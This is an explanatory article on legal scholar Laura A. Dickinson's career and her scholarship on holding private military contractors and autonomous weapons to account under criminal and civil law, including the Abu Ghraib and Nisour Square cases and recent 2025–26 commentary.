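# Laura A. Dickinson's career and work on legal accountability, from military contractors to autonomous weapons

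## Education, clerkships, teaching posts and government service

Laura A. Dickinson is a legal scholar who holds the Lyle T. Alverson chair at the George Washington University Law School (GW Law) in Washington, where she works on national security, human rights, the law of armed conflict and the privatisation of foreign affairs. She became known for *Outsourcing War and Peace*, a 2011 book on governments that hire companies for military and security work, and in 2018 she published chapters on weapons that choose their own targets. Both subjects raise much the same legal problem. When a government gives a task that can kill people to someone, or something, other than its own soldiers, and the task goes wrong, it is hard to find a person who must answer for it. No personal reason for her move from one subject to the other is on record.

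The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is the international rules on how parties may fight a war. A war crime is a serious violation of those rules for which a court can punish an individual, usually only if the act was intentional or reckless. A private military contractor is a company, or its employee, that a government pays for military or security work such as guarding, interrogation, maintenance or intelligence analysis. The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that a human operator has selected.

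### Training, early posts and early writing

Dickinson earned a bachelor's degree from Harvard College and a law degree from Yale Law School. According to her GW Law faculty biography, *Laura A. Dickinson*, she then clerked for three judges, a job in which a young lawyer researches cases and helps draft opinions. She worked for Dorothy Nelson of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from the western states, and for Supreme Court justices Harry Blackmun and Stephen Breyer, who succeeded Blackmun in 1994.

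Dickinson's first listed government post was at the State Department, as senior policy adviser to Harold Hongju Koh, the Assistant Secretary of State for Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor. GW Law gives no dates for the job, but Koh ran that bureau from 1998 to 2001, so the job came just before her first listed teaching post.

That post was at the University of Connecticut School of Law, where she taught from 2001 to 2008. She spent 2006–07 at Princeton University's Law and Public Affairs Program as a visiting research scholar and visiting professor. From 2008 to 2011 she was Foundation Professor of Law at Arizona State University and faculty director of its Center for Law and Global Affairs. She has been at George Washington since then, for much of that time as Oswald Symister Colclough Research Professor of Law. The law school's magazine still used that title in autumn 2024, but a newsletter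 from early 2026 uses the Alverson title.

Dickinson's years in Connecticut began as the United States was deciding how to try terrorism suspects after the attacks of 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush chose military commissions, which are panels of officers outside the ordinary courts. Her 2002 article *Using Legal Process to Fight Terrorism*, in the *Southern California Law Review*, covered detention, the commissions and the alternative of international tribunals. *The Promise of Hybrid Courts* followed a year later in the *American Journal of International Law*. In hybrid courts, national and international judges hear cases together, as they had recently done in Kosovo, East Timor and Sierra Leone. Dickinson argued that such courts could win more local legitimacy than a distant tribunal and could leave local judges and lawyers better trained.

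She has kept up both interests. In 2018 she co-wrote an American Bar Association report on the future of the military commissions at Guantanamo Bay, where the United States was still trying detainees. In February 2023 she led a GW Law workshop for officials, practitioners and scholars on how far the United States could cooperate with the International Criminal Court over atrocities in Ukraine. She also held a public conversation there with Beth Van Schaack, then the US ambassador-at-large for global criminal justice. West Point Press published the full workshop report.

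Several of Dickinson's posts outside the university have concerned technology or war. She was a Future of War Fellow in the International Security Program of New America, a Washington think tank. At the American Society of International Law, the field's main professional body in the United States, she sat on the Executive Council and co-chaired the International Law and Technology Section. A biography posted by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces lists her as a senior fellow of the Lieber Center for Law and Land Warfare at West Point and as the winner of the Mike Lewis Prize for National Security Law Scholarship, for her 2021 *Utah Law Review* article "National Security Policymaking in the Shadow of International Law".

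### The year at the Defense Department

In 2016–17 Dickinson spent a year as Special Counsel to the General Counsel of the Department of Defense, the department's chief lawyer. She advised that office and had no command role or power to prosecute.

GW Law's *Professor Dickinson Receives Secretary of Defense Medal for Exceptional Public Service* (2017) gives the fullest public account of her work at the Defense Department. Dickinson helped resolve open issues for the December 2016 update of the Law of War Manual, the department's guide to the law of armed conflict. She helped write the General Counsel's speeches, including one at New York University in November 2016 on how the law of targeting applies to the modern battlefield. She advised on targeting, detention, the International Criminal Court and accountability for ISIS atrocities. She helped draft letters giving the General Counsel's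 statement of the department's views on Supreme Court litigation to the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court. She also researched possible policies for service members' use of social media.

This notice of an honour comes from her employer and is generous in tone. It calls her "instrumental" to the manual's update but doesn't identify the passages she worked on. Neither contractors nor autonomous weapons are among the subjects it lists. Much of a Pentagon lawyer's work never becomes public, so the omission proves little, but it would still be a guess to present the 2018 chapters as a product of her year there, even though the dates fit. Dickinson's own comments in the notice are about teaching. She said the daily work raised the same issues of international and national security law that she saw in her casebooks, and she hoped to bring some of her Pentagon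 colleagues to class as guest speakers.

Dickinson received the medal in July 2017 for the year's service. GW Law calls it "Exceptional Public Service" in her faculty biography and in the headline of its notice, but "Outstanding Public Service" in the text of the notice. The text describes the Outstanding Public Service medal as the second highest award the Secretary of Defense gives to non-career federal employees, private citizens and foreign nationals.

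### The programme at George Washington

Dickinson is also a faculty co-director of the law school's National Security, Cybersecurity, and Foreign Relations Law Program. GW Law's *National Security, Cybersecurity, and Foreign Relations Law Brochure* lists her in that role with Edward Swaine, a scholar of US foreign relations law. The programme's director is Lisa Schenck, an associate dean and former judge who retired from the Army's legal corps as a colonel. GW Law (2024) also called Dickinson co-director in its autumn magazine, as did a GW Law newsletter in early 2026. The start date of her co-directorship is unclear, and neither her faculty biography nor the directory in GW Law's *National Security Faculty* mentions the role.

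Students can take the programme as a concentration within the three-year law degree, as a one-subject master's for lawyers, or as a master's for professionals who do not want to practise law. The brochure advertises more than 50 courses, including ones on counterterrorism, intelligence law, nuclear non-proliferation, cybersecurity, and artificial intelligence law and policy. More than 75 practitioners teach part-time, and several have held senior military legal posts. Stuart Risch, until recently the Army's top uniformed lawyer, was teaching the law of war in the spring of 2026.

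Dickinson's most recent book project is *Big Data and Armed Conflict*, a volume she edited for a series sponsored by West Point's Lieber Center. She led a panel on it at the law school in 2024, where she told the audience that data is both a tool and a target in war. An army can use it to decide whom to attack, and an enemy can erase or alter it. Among other questions, the panel discussed whether erasing data legally counts as an "attack", which is harder to answer when civilian and military records are stored in the same place.

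### Commentary in 2025 and 2026

Since mid-2025 Dickinson has appeared often in the press, nearly always to discuss limits on the president's use of the military, beginning with troops in American cities. During President Donald Trump's second term, the administration took federal control of National Guard units, the part-time forces that state governors normally command, in Los Angeles, Chicago and Portland. Guard units also deployed in Memphis and Washington. Dickinson called the California deployment "disturbingly broad", according to GW Law's *Lawfare Daily* notice. When troops arrived in Washington in August 2025, she told Scripps News how Guard training differs from police training, especially on protecting constitutional rights, according to GW Law's *WTOP-FM* (2025) notice.

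The Posse Comitatus Act generally bars federal military personnel from acting as police. The Insurrection Act of 1807 makes an exception, allowing troops to make arrests and carry out searches. A president can invoke it when a state asks for help. The state's consent isn't required if rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it "impracticable" to enforce federal law, or if the president is putting down an insurrection that hinders the law's execution. Presidents have used the Act only about 30 times, most recently in the 1992 Los Angeles riots.

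In January 2026 Trump threatened to invoke the Insurrection Act in Minnesota, where protests had followed an immigration agent's fatal shooting of a Minneapolis woman. "While it seems very broad on its face, it's not a blank check," Dickinson said in Michigan Public's *Trump threatened to invoke the Insurrection Act (again). What is it?* (2026), an NPR story. She argued that using the Act against ordinary crime, or to enforce immigration law, would depart sharply from past practice and would probably end up in court. In the same story, William Banks, an emeritus professor at Syracuse University, pointed instead to the Act's undefined terms and its lack of any time limit or role for Congress. The two positions are compatible, but the limit Dickinson describes depends on courts being willing to enforce it, and they have rarely tested the Act.

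Her comments on the boat strikes were blunter. From September 2025, in the Caribbean and off the Pacific coasts of Latin America, the US military attacked boats that the administration said were smuggling drugs. The strikes on 2 September caused the most controversy. The *Washington Post* reported that a second strike that day killed two survivors of the first, in line with an order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to kill everyone. Trump said Hegseth denied giving such an order. The White House said Hegseth had authorised Admiral Frank Bradley to conduct the strikes, and that Bradley had acted lawfully and in self-defence.

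In Reuters' *White House defends US attack on boat from Venezuela as lawful* (2025), Dickinson replied that most legal experts do not think the strikes are part of an armed conflict. Outside an armed conflict, she said, lethal force is lawful only as a last resort, and the killing "would be murder". If there were an armed conflict, killing survivors "would likely be a war crime".

The administration answered that it had designated the smugglers as foreign terrorist organisations. That designation is made under US law and does not settle whether a war exists. The point about survivors holds either way. The Law of War Manual, which Dickinson had helped to update nine years earlier, forbids knowingly attacking shipwrecked people unless they act with hostility or try to escape. At the start of December 2025, Reuters counted at least 76 deaths in the strikes. By the first week of May 2026, the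 figure was at least 190, according to The Nation (2026).

The strikes also made the old question of when troops must obey orders more pressing. In November 2025 a group of Democratic lawmakers released a video reminding troops that they can refuse illegal orders, and Trump accused them of sedition. The White House press secretary said the video encouraged troops to defy lawful orders, although, as PolitiFact pointed out, the lawmakers had spoken of unlawful ones. Dickinson told CBS News that troops must follow legal orders but not unlawful ones, according to GW Law's notice *Trump administration investigates 5 Democrats over their video to troops*. Relying on that rule is dangerous because, as the Project On Government Oversight's *Fact Sheet Refusing Unlawful Orders* notes, anyone who refuses an order faces prosecution by the same chain of command that gave it.

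In the spring of 2026 Dickinson signed an open letter on the US war with Iran, as did Koh, her former superior at the State Department. Georgetown Law's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026) announced the letter on 2 April, and Just Security, a national security blog to which Dickinson regularly contributes, published the text. The letter is a collective document, so its wording cannot be attributed to her individually. The signatories warned that Trump's threatened attacks on Iran's infrastructure could entail war crimes. They also objected to changes inside the Defense Department, where Hegseth had removed senior military lawyers, replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and abolished teams that worked to limit harm to civilians. They wrote that those removals directly undermined legal oversight of combat operations.

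## Holding private military contractors to account

Dickinson's *Outsourcing War and Peace* (Yale University Press, 2011) opens with four incidents, recounted in a review by Snyder (2012). In September 2007, Blackwater guards killed seventeen Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square. In April 2006, a shift leader from the firm Triple Canopy riddled a string of stopped cars and trucks with bullets. At Abu Ghraib prison, contract interrogators and translators committed some of the worst abuses of detainees. Of the $43.8 million that the State Department paid the firm DynCorp for a police training camp, $4.2 million went to twenty VIP trailers and an Olympic-size pool.

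Dickinson wrote in *Book Discussion "Outsourcing War and Peace"*, a 2012 symposium on the law blog Opinio Juris, that at the peak of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan the US government had hired roughly 260,000 contractors, more than the number of troops it had there. The contractors delivered meals, cleaned latrines and maintained weapons. They also guarded bases, diplomats and convoys, helped operate drones and at times interrogated prisoners.

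Dickinson argues that the use of military contractors puts "public values" at risk. By this she means respect for human dignity, including the idea that force has limits even in war, as well as public participation in decisions, transparency and accountability. Soldiers who commit atrocities face a military justice system, but contractors faced nothing comparable. Twelve soldiers were prosecuted over Abu Ghraib, but by 2012 no contractor had been punished. Dickinson did not claim that abuse was typical of contractors, though military lawyers told her of up to two alleged abuses of force a week by security contractors in some areas.

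Allison Stanger, a political scientist at Middlebury College, asked in the symposium whether public values can survive once private employees do the work of civil servants. In her closing post for the *Book Discussion*, Dickinson (2012) acknowledged that the question needed a deeper philosophical debate. She answered briefly that a value like human dignity concerns the public no matter who upholds it, so private people can protect it and sometimes must.

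Dickinson thinks foreign affairs contracting is here to stay and does not propose a general ban, though she suggests Congress might consider forbidding companies to do particular jobs, such as security and interrogation. Much of the book depends on this political forecast. Isenberg (2011), in *Book Review*, describes the history behind it. Contracting spread through the Pentagon one position at a time, because contractors were politically easier to add than officials and quicker to hire. Once a company had the job, the government found it hard to take back.

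The book won Chicago-Kent College of Law's Roy C. Palmer Civil Liberties Prize. Anderson (2012), in *Readings*, called it quite possibly the most important work on the subject since Peter Singer's *Corporate Warriors* (2003), though he noted that many readers, including himself, would disagree with some part of it.

### Prosecutions and lawsuits

The most familiar of the book's four mechanisms is taking contractors to court. The main criminal statute is the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act, which lets US courts try contractors for serious crimes abroad. It clearly covers people working for the Defense Department, but it is less clear whether it covers those hired by other agencies, such as Blackwater's guards in Nisour Square, who worked for the State Department. In 2011 Dickinson backed an unsuccessful bill to close that gap, but she thought enforcement mattered more. Contractor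 cases had gone to federal prosecutors' offices around the country, where lawyers often lacked the experience for them or had other priorities. She told Harper's in *Six Questions for Laura Dickinson* (2011) that the Justice Department needed a designated office for such cases, with a duty to report on its efforts.

The Nisour Square case shows how difficult it is to hold contractors to account. FBI investigators took two weeks to reach the scene. Prosecutors charged five guards in December 2008. A judge dismissed the case a year later, largely because of problems with the evidence, but an appeals court reinstated it in April 2011. In 2014 a jury in Washington convicted four guards, one of murder and three of manslaughter. An appeals court overturned the murder conviction, and another jury convicted the same man again in 2018. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

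Criminal law did reach State Department contractors, but it took seven years and a great deal of effort. The pardons showed that the president can still cancel the punishment, a weakness that neither a broader statute nor a specialist office could have fixed.

Military courts are another possible venue, because Congress has expanded their power to try contractors. Dickinson wanted them to play a larger part. Many in the military were reluctant to use this power, which some commentators called "the gift the military didn't want". They worried about the resources required and saw the power mainly as a backstop for when civilian authorities failed.

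Steve Vladeck, a law professor, raised the opposite worry in the symposium, that US prosecutors might charge contractors abroad over acts too remote from the military mission, which could be unwise or even unconstitutional. His example was the Brehm case, in which the United States prosecuted a South African contractor for a stabbing at a base in Afghanistan. Dickinson (2012) replied in the *Book Discussion* that too few prosecutions was by far the bigger problem. She added that broad US authority over contractors in a war zone, even for acts outside their duties, might help build the respect for law that she found lacking in their firms. This policy argument doesn't fully address Vladeck's constitutional concern.

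Victims can also sue for damages, and the Abu Ghraib cases show how much depends on which law they use. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), former detainees sued Titan, which supplied translators, and CACI, which supplied interrogators. The trial judge gave Titan immunity because government personnel closely supervised its translators, but let the claims against CACI proceed. The federal appeals court in Washington then ruled for both companies. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some suits against the government but not suits over combat activities, and the court held that this exception also displaced state-law claims against contractors integrated into those activities. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2011.

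Dickinson preferred the trial judge's distinction. She argued that a contractor who acts under close official supervision is in effect an arm of the government, unlike one who works largely unsupervised. This distinction is workable, but if officials themselves direct the abuse, the contractor can share the government's protection and the victim may have nobody to sue.

A second case against CACI lasted far longer. Iraqi detainees sued in Virginia in 2008, with twenty claims under state law and the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that gives federal courts jurisdiction over foreigners' suits for wrongs that violate international law. Only two reached trial, for conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. The first jury, in 2024, could not agree. In November of that year a second jury awarded three plaintiffs (a school principal, a fruit vendor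 and a journalist) $3 million each in compensation and $11 million each in punitive damages, $42 million in all. Their lawyers at the Center for Constitutional Rights wrote in *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026) that no other suit by victims of US torture after September 2001 has made it to trial.

In March 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, upheld the verdict on first appeal by two votes to one. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case*, the court rejected CACI's claim to share the government's immunity because the company had never argued that the government authorised the specific acts at issue.

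In June 2026, the Supreme Court changed the law governing the case, holding in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that judges may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute for violations of international norms. It left open only claims for wrongs corresponding to three that eighteenth-century lawyers recognised: violating safe conducts, infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy. The Abu Ghraib plaintiffs replied that their claims corresponded to piracy. They argued that CACI had pursued profit through cruelty, without a sovereign's authority and beyond any foreign sovereign's jurisdiction, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026).

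The Fourth Circuit rejected this on 28 August in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026). It withdrew its March opinion and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case without prejudice, so the dismissal does not itself bar a new suit. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum, who had dissented in March, added that piracy requires robbery on the high seas. The August opinion does not disturb the jury's findings about what happened in the prison. On 30 November the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026). They argue that their case meets the conditions *Cisco* left in place.

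Some of the state-law claims that *Saleh* had blocked can now go ahead. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone Are Not Preempted* describes *Hencely v. Fluor*, in which a soldier wounded in a 2016 suicide bombing by a Fluor worker at a US base in Afghanistan sued the contractor for negligence under South Carolina law. In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court let the suit proceed because it concerned conduct that the military had not authorised and that allegedly broke its instructions. Federal law displaces such a claim only where the contractor's conduct can fairly count as the military's own. *No Blanket Immunity on the Battlefield*, a note by the law firm FBT Gibbons, concludes that the decision abrogates the *Saleh* doctrine.

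The new test is close to the distinction Dickinson defended in 2011, though there is no sign that the Court took it from her. It probably comes too late to help the three Iraqis, whose state-law claims were no longer in the case by the time of trial. Time limits would be an obvious obstacle to new claims over events in 2003.

### Contract terms and accreditation

Dickinson saw more promise in the contract, which the government writes before anyone deploys, than in lawsuits, which come after the harm. She had been working on the idea since at least 2006, when she published the article "Torture and Contract". Isenberg lists four practices she recommends for agencies: writing public standards, such as human rights rules, into the contract; setting benchmarks and employing enough trained people to check performance; requiring accreditation from an independent body; and having more ways to enforce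 the terms.

US contracts for private prisons and welfare programmes usually contain clear benchmarks, but Dickinson found none in the publicly available Iraq contracts for military services. One agreement, with Military Professional Resources, Inc., stated only that the company would provide interpreters. It didn't require them to be competent or include a way to measure whether they were. An official who wanted to penalise bad interpreting would have struggled to identify a breach.

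Contract terms can cover conduct that no prosecutor would take on, such as poor training, careless vetting or failure to report a shooting, and they can apply to employees of any nationality. But the right to enforce them usually belongs to the agency that wants the work done. Jeffrey Walker, then an assistant dean at St. John's University School of Law, pointed out in the symposium that agencies rarely terminate a contract because the company has defaulted. Dickinson agreed and said agencies must make more use of termination and of debarment, which bars a company from future government work.

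By Dickinson's own account, many government contracts attract little real competition. A department that depends on a company to guard its diplomats cannot easily dismiss it if no other company can take over. DynCorp's history suggests how weak the threat of dismissal can be. Baylis (2012) notes in a review titled *Outsourcing War and Peace* that DynCorp employees trafficked girls and women into brothels while carrying out US contracts in Bosnia. The State Department later hired the firm for a police camp with an Olympic-size pool.

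Accreditation is meant to take some of the burden off the agency. An outside body sets standards and checks companies against them, and governments agree to hire only those that pass. In 2011 Dickinson described such a body being developed for security firms, with members from government, industry and civil society. She thought it would be an important tool, but said its effectiveness would depend on details still to be decided. The International Code of Conduct Association, founded in Geneva in 2013, has members from the same three groups. Private clients and aid organisations can also put pressure on companies by requiring accreditation, but it has little force if the largest customer ignores it.

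### A voice for the people affected

Dickinson's third mechanism is public participation, which depends on information. Voters and legislators can't object to contracts they have never seen, and agencies often negotiate them in secret and without competition. She wanted the government to disclose key terms and report every case of contractor abuse. In 2012 the Defense Department still could not give even an accurate count of contractors in Afghanistan, partly because the State Department and the US aid agency did not supply comparable data.

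Deborah Pearlstein, another participant in the symposium, saw privatisation as one part of a wider weakening of checks on the power to make war, perhaps going back to the end of the citizen-soldier. Dickinson largely agreed, but suspected that privatisation stood out in how much it reduced transparency. Contractor deaths support her point. Her colleague Steven Schooner and a student, Collin Swan, documented more than 2,000 in the two wars, about a quarter of all casualties, and Dickinson called this a largely hidden story.

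Disclosure in Washington does little for people in the host country, such as an Iraqi family whose car a guard has shot at, and they have no vote there. Dickinson proposed that contracts include a way for them to lodge complaints, as the World Bank's do. She went further and suggested replacing some contracts with trusts. A bystander generally has no rights under an ordinary contract between the government and a company. In a trust, one party hands property or a task to a trustee, who owes duties directly to a third group, the beneficiaries. The government would hand the task to the company as trustee, and the local population would be the beneficiaries.

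This would give affected people standing in the arrangement from the start, so they would not have to wait for a court to create it. They would still need somewhere to enforce their rights, in a language they can use and at a cost they can afford. A government would also have to agree to give foreigners rights against its own contractor.

### What military lawyers told Dickinson

The last mechanism in the book operates inside an organisation, before anyone considers suing. Dickinson's account of it draws on her interviews with uniformed lawyers of the Judge Advocate General's Corps (JAGs) who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan. Her study, *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (2010), published in the *American Journal of International Law*, examines how lawyers who deploy with troops can help to produce decisions that comply with international law. It finds that they are most likely to succeed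 when certain organisational features are present.

Isenberg, who thought this the most useful chapter of the book, describes how those features work. JAGs train troops in the use of force before and during deployment. They also go out on missions, which earns them the commander's trust, so the commander listens when they advise on whether a planned strike would be, in the soldiers' phrase, "a good shoot or a bad shoot". They can object to a commander's decision because their first duty is to the Army rather than the unit, and they can appeal to more senior lawyers if they meet resistance.

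*Military Lawyers, Private Contractors, and the Problem of International Law Compliance*, a companion article of the same year, argues that security companies mostly lack this arrangement, according to the ASU News summary *Dickinson article in NYU journal*. Company lawyers tend to stay at headquarters, where they draft codes of conduct and hire outside counsel. Isenberg reports that no known case of possibly unjustified force by security contractors in Iraq or Afghanistan since 2001 had first come to light through a company lawyer.

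Dickinson proposed that military lawyers train and advise contractors who are authorised to use force, and that companies appoint their own internal equivalents. She saw a possible step towards the second remedy when Blackwater, by then renamed Xe, made the former attorney general John Ashcroft its lead ethics agent. Isenberg's account gives reason to doubt that a company can copy the JAG model by creating a post. He asks whether anyone seriously imagines that a company lawyer who had complained about Abu Ghraib would have kept the job. Unlike a JAG, who can turn to a separate chain of command, a company lawyer has only superiors who work for the same firm. Relying on military lawyers avoids that problem, but it gives the military a responsibility it was reluctant to accept.

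Interviews are a good way to learn how lawyers understand their work and what they think makes commanders listen, but a poor way to measure how often commanders do listen. The interviewees were describing their own usefulness and had reasons to protect the military's good name. Their accounts would leave out decisions that never reached a lawyer and advice that the lawyer was wrong to give. Interviews alone also can't separate the effect of the lawyers from that of training, discipline or the fear of court martial. Dickinson recognised some of these limits in the book, writing that the lawyers do not always succeed and that it would be "simplistic" to take their accounts as proof that the US military always obeys international law.

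### Whether the government would enforce strict contracts

In response to the book, Chris Borgen, who writes for Opinio Juris, asked why the executive would want to supervise outsourcing better when outsourcing expands its power. Contractors let a president fight with fewer troops and less public attention. Strict contract terms, public reports and active prosecutors would reduce that advantage.

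Dickinson conceded that the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations had all found that contracting made war politically easier. But she thought the government used contractors mainly because it believed companies do things more cheaply than officials, a belief it had often acted on "without doing the math". If so, much of the weak oversight is due to neglect, and better information could help correct it. The Commission on Wartime Contracting gave her some of that information when it concluded that waste and fraud in Iraq and Afghanistan had cost taxpayers more than $30 billion.

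Her reply explains why governments outsource better than it explains why they would supervise contractors. An administration may hire contractors hoping to save money and still come to like the cover they provide. Dickinson's own book contains evidence for Borgen's side. She writes that the executive branch that may have authorised abusive conduct also decides whether to prosecute it, and that officials appear to have used outsourcing in Vietnam to escape outside oversight. The Army's Special Forces also ran units of hired Vietnamese fighters there and, by Isenberg's account, supervised them much more closely than the government supervises modern contractors, which suggests that the military could closely supervise hired forces when it wanted to.

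The response to Nisour Square was mixed. After the scandal made loose contracts embarrassing, the Bush administration began, late in its term, to harmonise the rules for contractors across agencies. The Obama administration continued this work and improved contract terms on training and the use of force. But in 2011 Dickinson told Harper's that the issue had "slipped a bit to the back burner", even as the State Department prepared to rely on more contractors in Iraq.

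That makes pressure from outside the executive important, and some of it comes from other governments. Scott Horton of *Harper's Magazine* observed in the symposium that weak accountability for contractors had complicated US negotiations over status-of-forces agreements, which set the legal status of American forces in a host country. Dickinson added the case of Raymond Davis, a contractor who reportedly killed two armed men in Lahore in 2011 and whose status fed Pakistani fears about outsourcing. A host country can respond to impunity with consequences that a contract clause cannot impose. The occupation authority in Iraq had given contractors immunity from Iraqi law, but after Nisour Square, an agreement that took effect in January 2009 put US contractors under Iraqi jurisdiction.

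## Why contractors and autonomous weapons together make blame harder to assign

Dickinson's *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* (2018) examines cases where a machine finds the target and employees of several companies keep the machine working. Nobody fires in the way the guards did at Nisour Square, where prosecutors could at least name the shooters. The chapter appeared in a Cambridge University Press volume on technology and human rights, edited by Molly Land and Jay Aronson. Dickinson wrote that few scholars, if any, had studied contractors and autonomous weapons together, though the use of both had grown in the same years and the weapons often depended on contractors to function.

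### The contractors behind a drone

Keeping a Predator or Reaper, the main US armed drones, on patrol for 24 hours takes around 350 people, many of them contractors. (Dickinson writes both "at least 350" and "up to 350".) The Global Hawk, a larger surveillance drone, needs 300 to 500. Contractors assemble and maintain the aircraft, and have reportedly fuelled them and loaded their ammunition at overseas bases. The Air Force says contractors don't pilot drones during the targeting part of a mission, but they do help with take-off and landing.

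Contractors often review live drone footage, and many can spot patterns on the ground more easily than the military staff they work with. The Air Force has said that contractors make no targeting decisions, but Dickinson doubts that their role is so clearly limited. She cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report suggesting that a contractor reviewing live footage had in effect directed a Navy SEAL to a particular target.

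Dickinson acknowledges that remotely piloted drones aren't autonomous weapons. The more autonomous systems she describes are mostly defensive. The Phalanx on US warships automatically detects and stops incoming missiles, and the Army's C-RAM does the same on land against rockets and mortar shells. When she wrote, more than thirty countries used such systems, generally in fixed positions away from civilians and mostly against objects rather than people. The operator often has only a moment to accept or override the machine's choice. Contractors also work on autonomous systems. Northrop Grumman employees and Navy personnel tested the X-47B, a drone that can take off and land by itself, and the company had a contract to install and maintain C-RAM at forward bases during the war in Afghanistan.

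### Intent, command and the missing subordinate

Dickinson limits her argument about blame to individual criminal responsibility, and she starts from the fact that most war crimes require proof of intent or recklessness. She draws on the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whose 2016 article "War Torts" separates easy cases from a hard one. In the easy cases, an engineer programs a weapon to hit civilians, or a commander orders its use for that purpose, and that person can be prosecuted. In the hard case, the weapon's action amounts to a serious violation, but no one intended it or was reckless, so no one is directly liable. Crootof preferred to fill this gap with civil liability rather than by making negligence a crime.

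A prosecutor might charge someone higher up under command responsibility, which can make superiors guilty of a crime they never wanted if they controlled the subordinate and knew, or should have known, what the subordinate was doing. But the doctrine assumes that someone further down had criminal intent, as Heather Roff, who writes on the ethics of war, pointed out in 2013. Aiding and abetting and joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that covers people who join a common criminal plan, make the same assumption. A weapon has no intent, so if the subordinate is a machine, there is no underlying crime for which the commander can be held responsible, even if the commander supervised it carelessly.

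Courts can try contractors for war crimes like anyone else, and private status has been no defence since the Nuremberg trials, but the officials above them are harder to hold responsible. International courts will convict a superior who had real control without formal authority, but an official who oversees a large contract in a general way probably has too little control over any one employee. Dickinson doesn't discuss the company's own managers. They might well have enough control, and the doctrine of superior responsibility can reach them because it applies to civilians too.

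Each person's part is also small. One contractor services the engine, another labels the video, and a third wrote the software years ago. Dickinson draws on the philosopher David Luban, who used Hannah Arendt's description of bureaucracy as "rule by Nobody" to explain how the Nazi state killed. Luban thought that Nazi functionaries who knew nothing of the killing were usually still culpable, because they had deliberately avoided finding out. It is harder to blame people who are honestly ignorant of what their organisation does, and Dickinson thinks automation and contracting together may produce organisations made up of such people.

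Dickinson may overstate how little these people know. Someone who loads bombs onto a Reaper knows they may be used to kill, and an analyst who watches live video of a house can guess that it may be a target. But they don't know that a particular strike will be unlawful, which is enough to defeat a charge based on intent. The legal argument therefore survives, but the comparison with Nazi Germany becomes looser, because the Nazi clerks served a plan to commit crimes, while a weapon may make an error without anyone having planned or committed a crime.

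### Convicting an organisation

If no single person is guilty enough, a court could try to condemn the organisation. The Allied prosecutors at Nuremberg tried this by accusing six organisations, including the SS, the Gestapo and the Reich Cabinet, alongside 22 individual defendants. The tribunal's charter let later courts convict people merely for belonging to an organisation that the tribunal had declared criminal, so prosecutors hoped to prove the case once against the group rather than separately for each member.

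The judges saw that this would save time, but they feared punishing innocent people. They declared only three of the six organisations criminal. A group had to have a common purpose and a connection with the crimes in the charter. The judges also excluded members who had not known of the criminal purposes and those whom the state had drafted, unless they had personally taken part in crimes. These limits meant that prosecutors still had to prove much of what they had hoped to avoid proving about each individual. According to Dickinson, most observers regard the experiment as a failure.

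Later tribunals relied on command responsibility and joint criminal enterprise, and met a similar objection when they applied these doctrines broadly. Allison Danner and Jenny Martinez warned in 2005 that such doctrines could become guilt by association. They wanted proof that each person had contributed substantially to a joint enterprise, and that a commander had been worse than ordinarily negligent. Dickinson accepts this reasoning but points out that it leaves many small contributions to an atrocity unpunished. The Nuremberg precedent is of little use for contractors anyway, because the judges' test first requires a common criminal purpose, which a company that maintains air defences would not have.

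### Whether control is enough

Jens David Ohlin, a scholar of international criminal law, thinks existing law can handle autonomous weapons. In a 2016 article he argued that a commander's responsibility depends on control. The doctrines that came out of Nuremberg dealt with leaders who used a bureaucracy to cause harm, and he reads them as applying whether or not the subordinate had criminal intent. They would then apply in much the same way to a commander who used a machine.

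Dickinson replies in a footnote that control over an ordinary bureaucracy does not translate easily to autonomous weapons, and that even a semi-autonomous system can have so many components that nobody has meaningful control. She adds that Ohlin himself requires the commander to have been at least reckless, and that in many cases nobody will have been.

Her point about recklessness is the more damaging one, but a commander can be reckless before the attack begins. A commander who deploys a weapon knowing that it often mistakes buses for military trucks has consciously taken that risk. Ohlin's view therefore works well for weapons with a known record of errors. Dickinson's objection holds for a failure that nobody had reason to expect, but it weakens each time the failure recurs because the next commander has been warned.

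### The Harpy

Dickinson uses the example of the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that, once a person launches it, finds an enemy radar by itself and dives into it. She calls it partially autonomous, but it appears to meet the US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon because nobody picks the particular radar after launch.

Suppose a Harpy kills many civilians in a way that seems to violate proportionality, the rule against attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Dickinson asks which of six people or groups should answer for it. The doctrines she has set out suggest a difficulty with each, though she doesn't go through them one by one.

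| Who might be to blame | Why a war crimes charge is difficult |
|---|---|
| The person who could have overridden the weapon | May have had seconds to react and no sign of civilians nearby |
| The commander of the area | Command responsibility needs a guilty subordinate, and a Harpy cannot be one |
| The officials who set the policy for its use | They approved a type of weapon and knew nothing of this attack |
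| The people who drafted the targeting criteria | They described enemy radars, perhaps quite correctly |
| The engineers | They built a weapon that finds radars, and it found one |
| Anyone who supplied intelligence | They passed on information but did not decide to attack |

The American and British governments have said that the last person to make a decision about an autonomous weapon's operation should be responsible. Dickinson finds this inadequate because no one person really makes the decision to strike.

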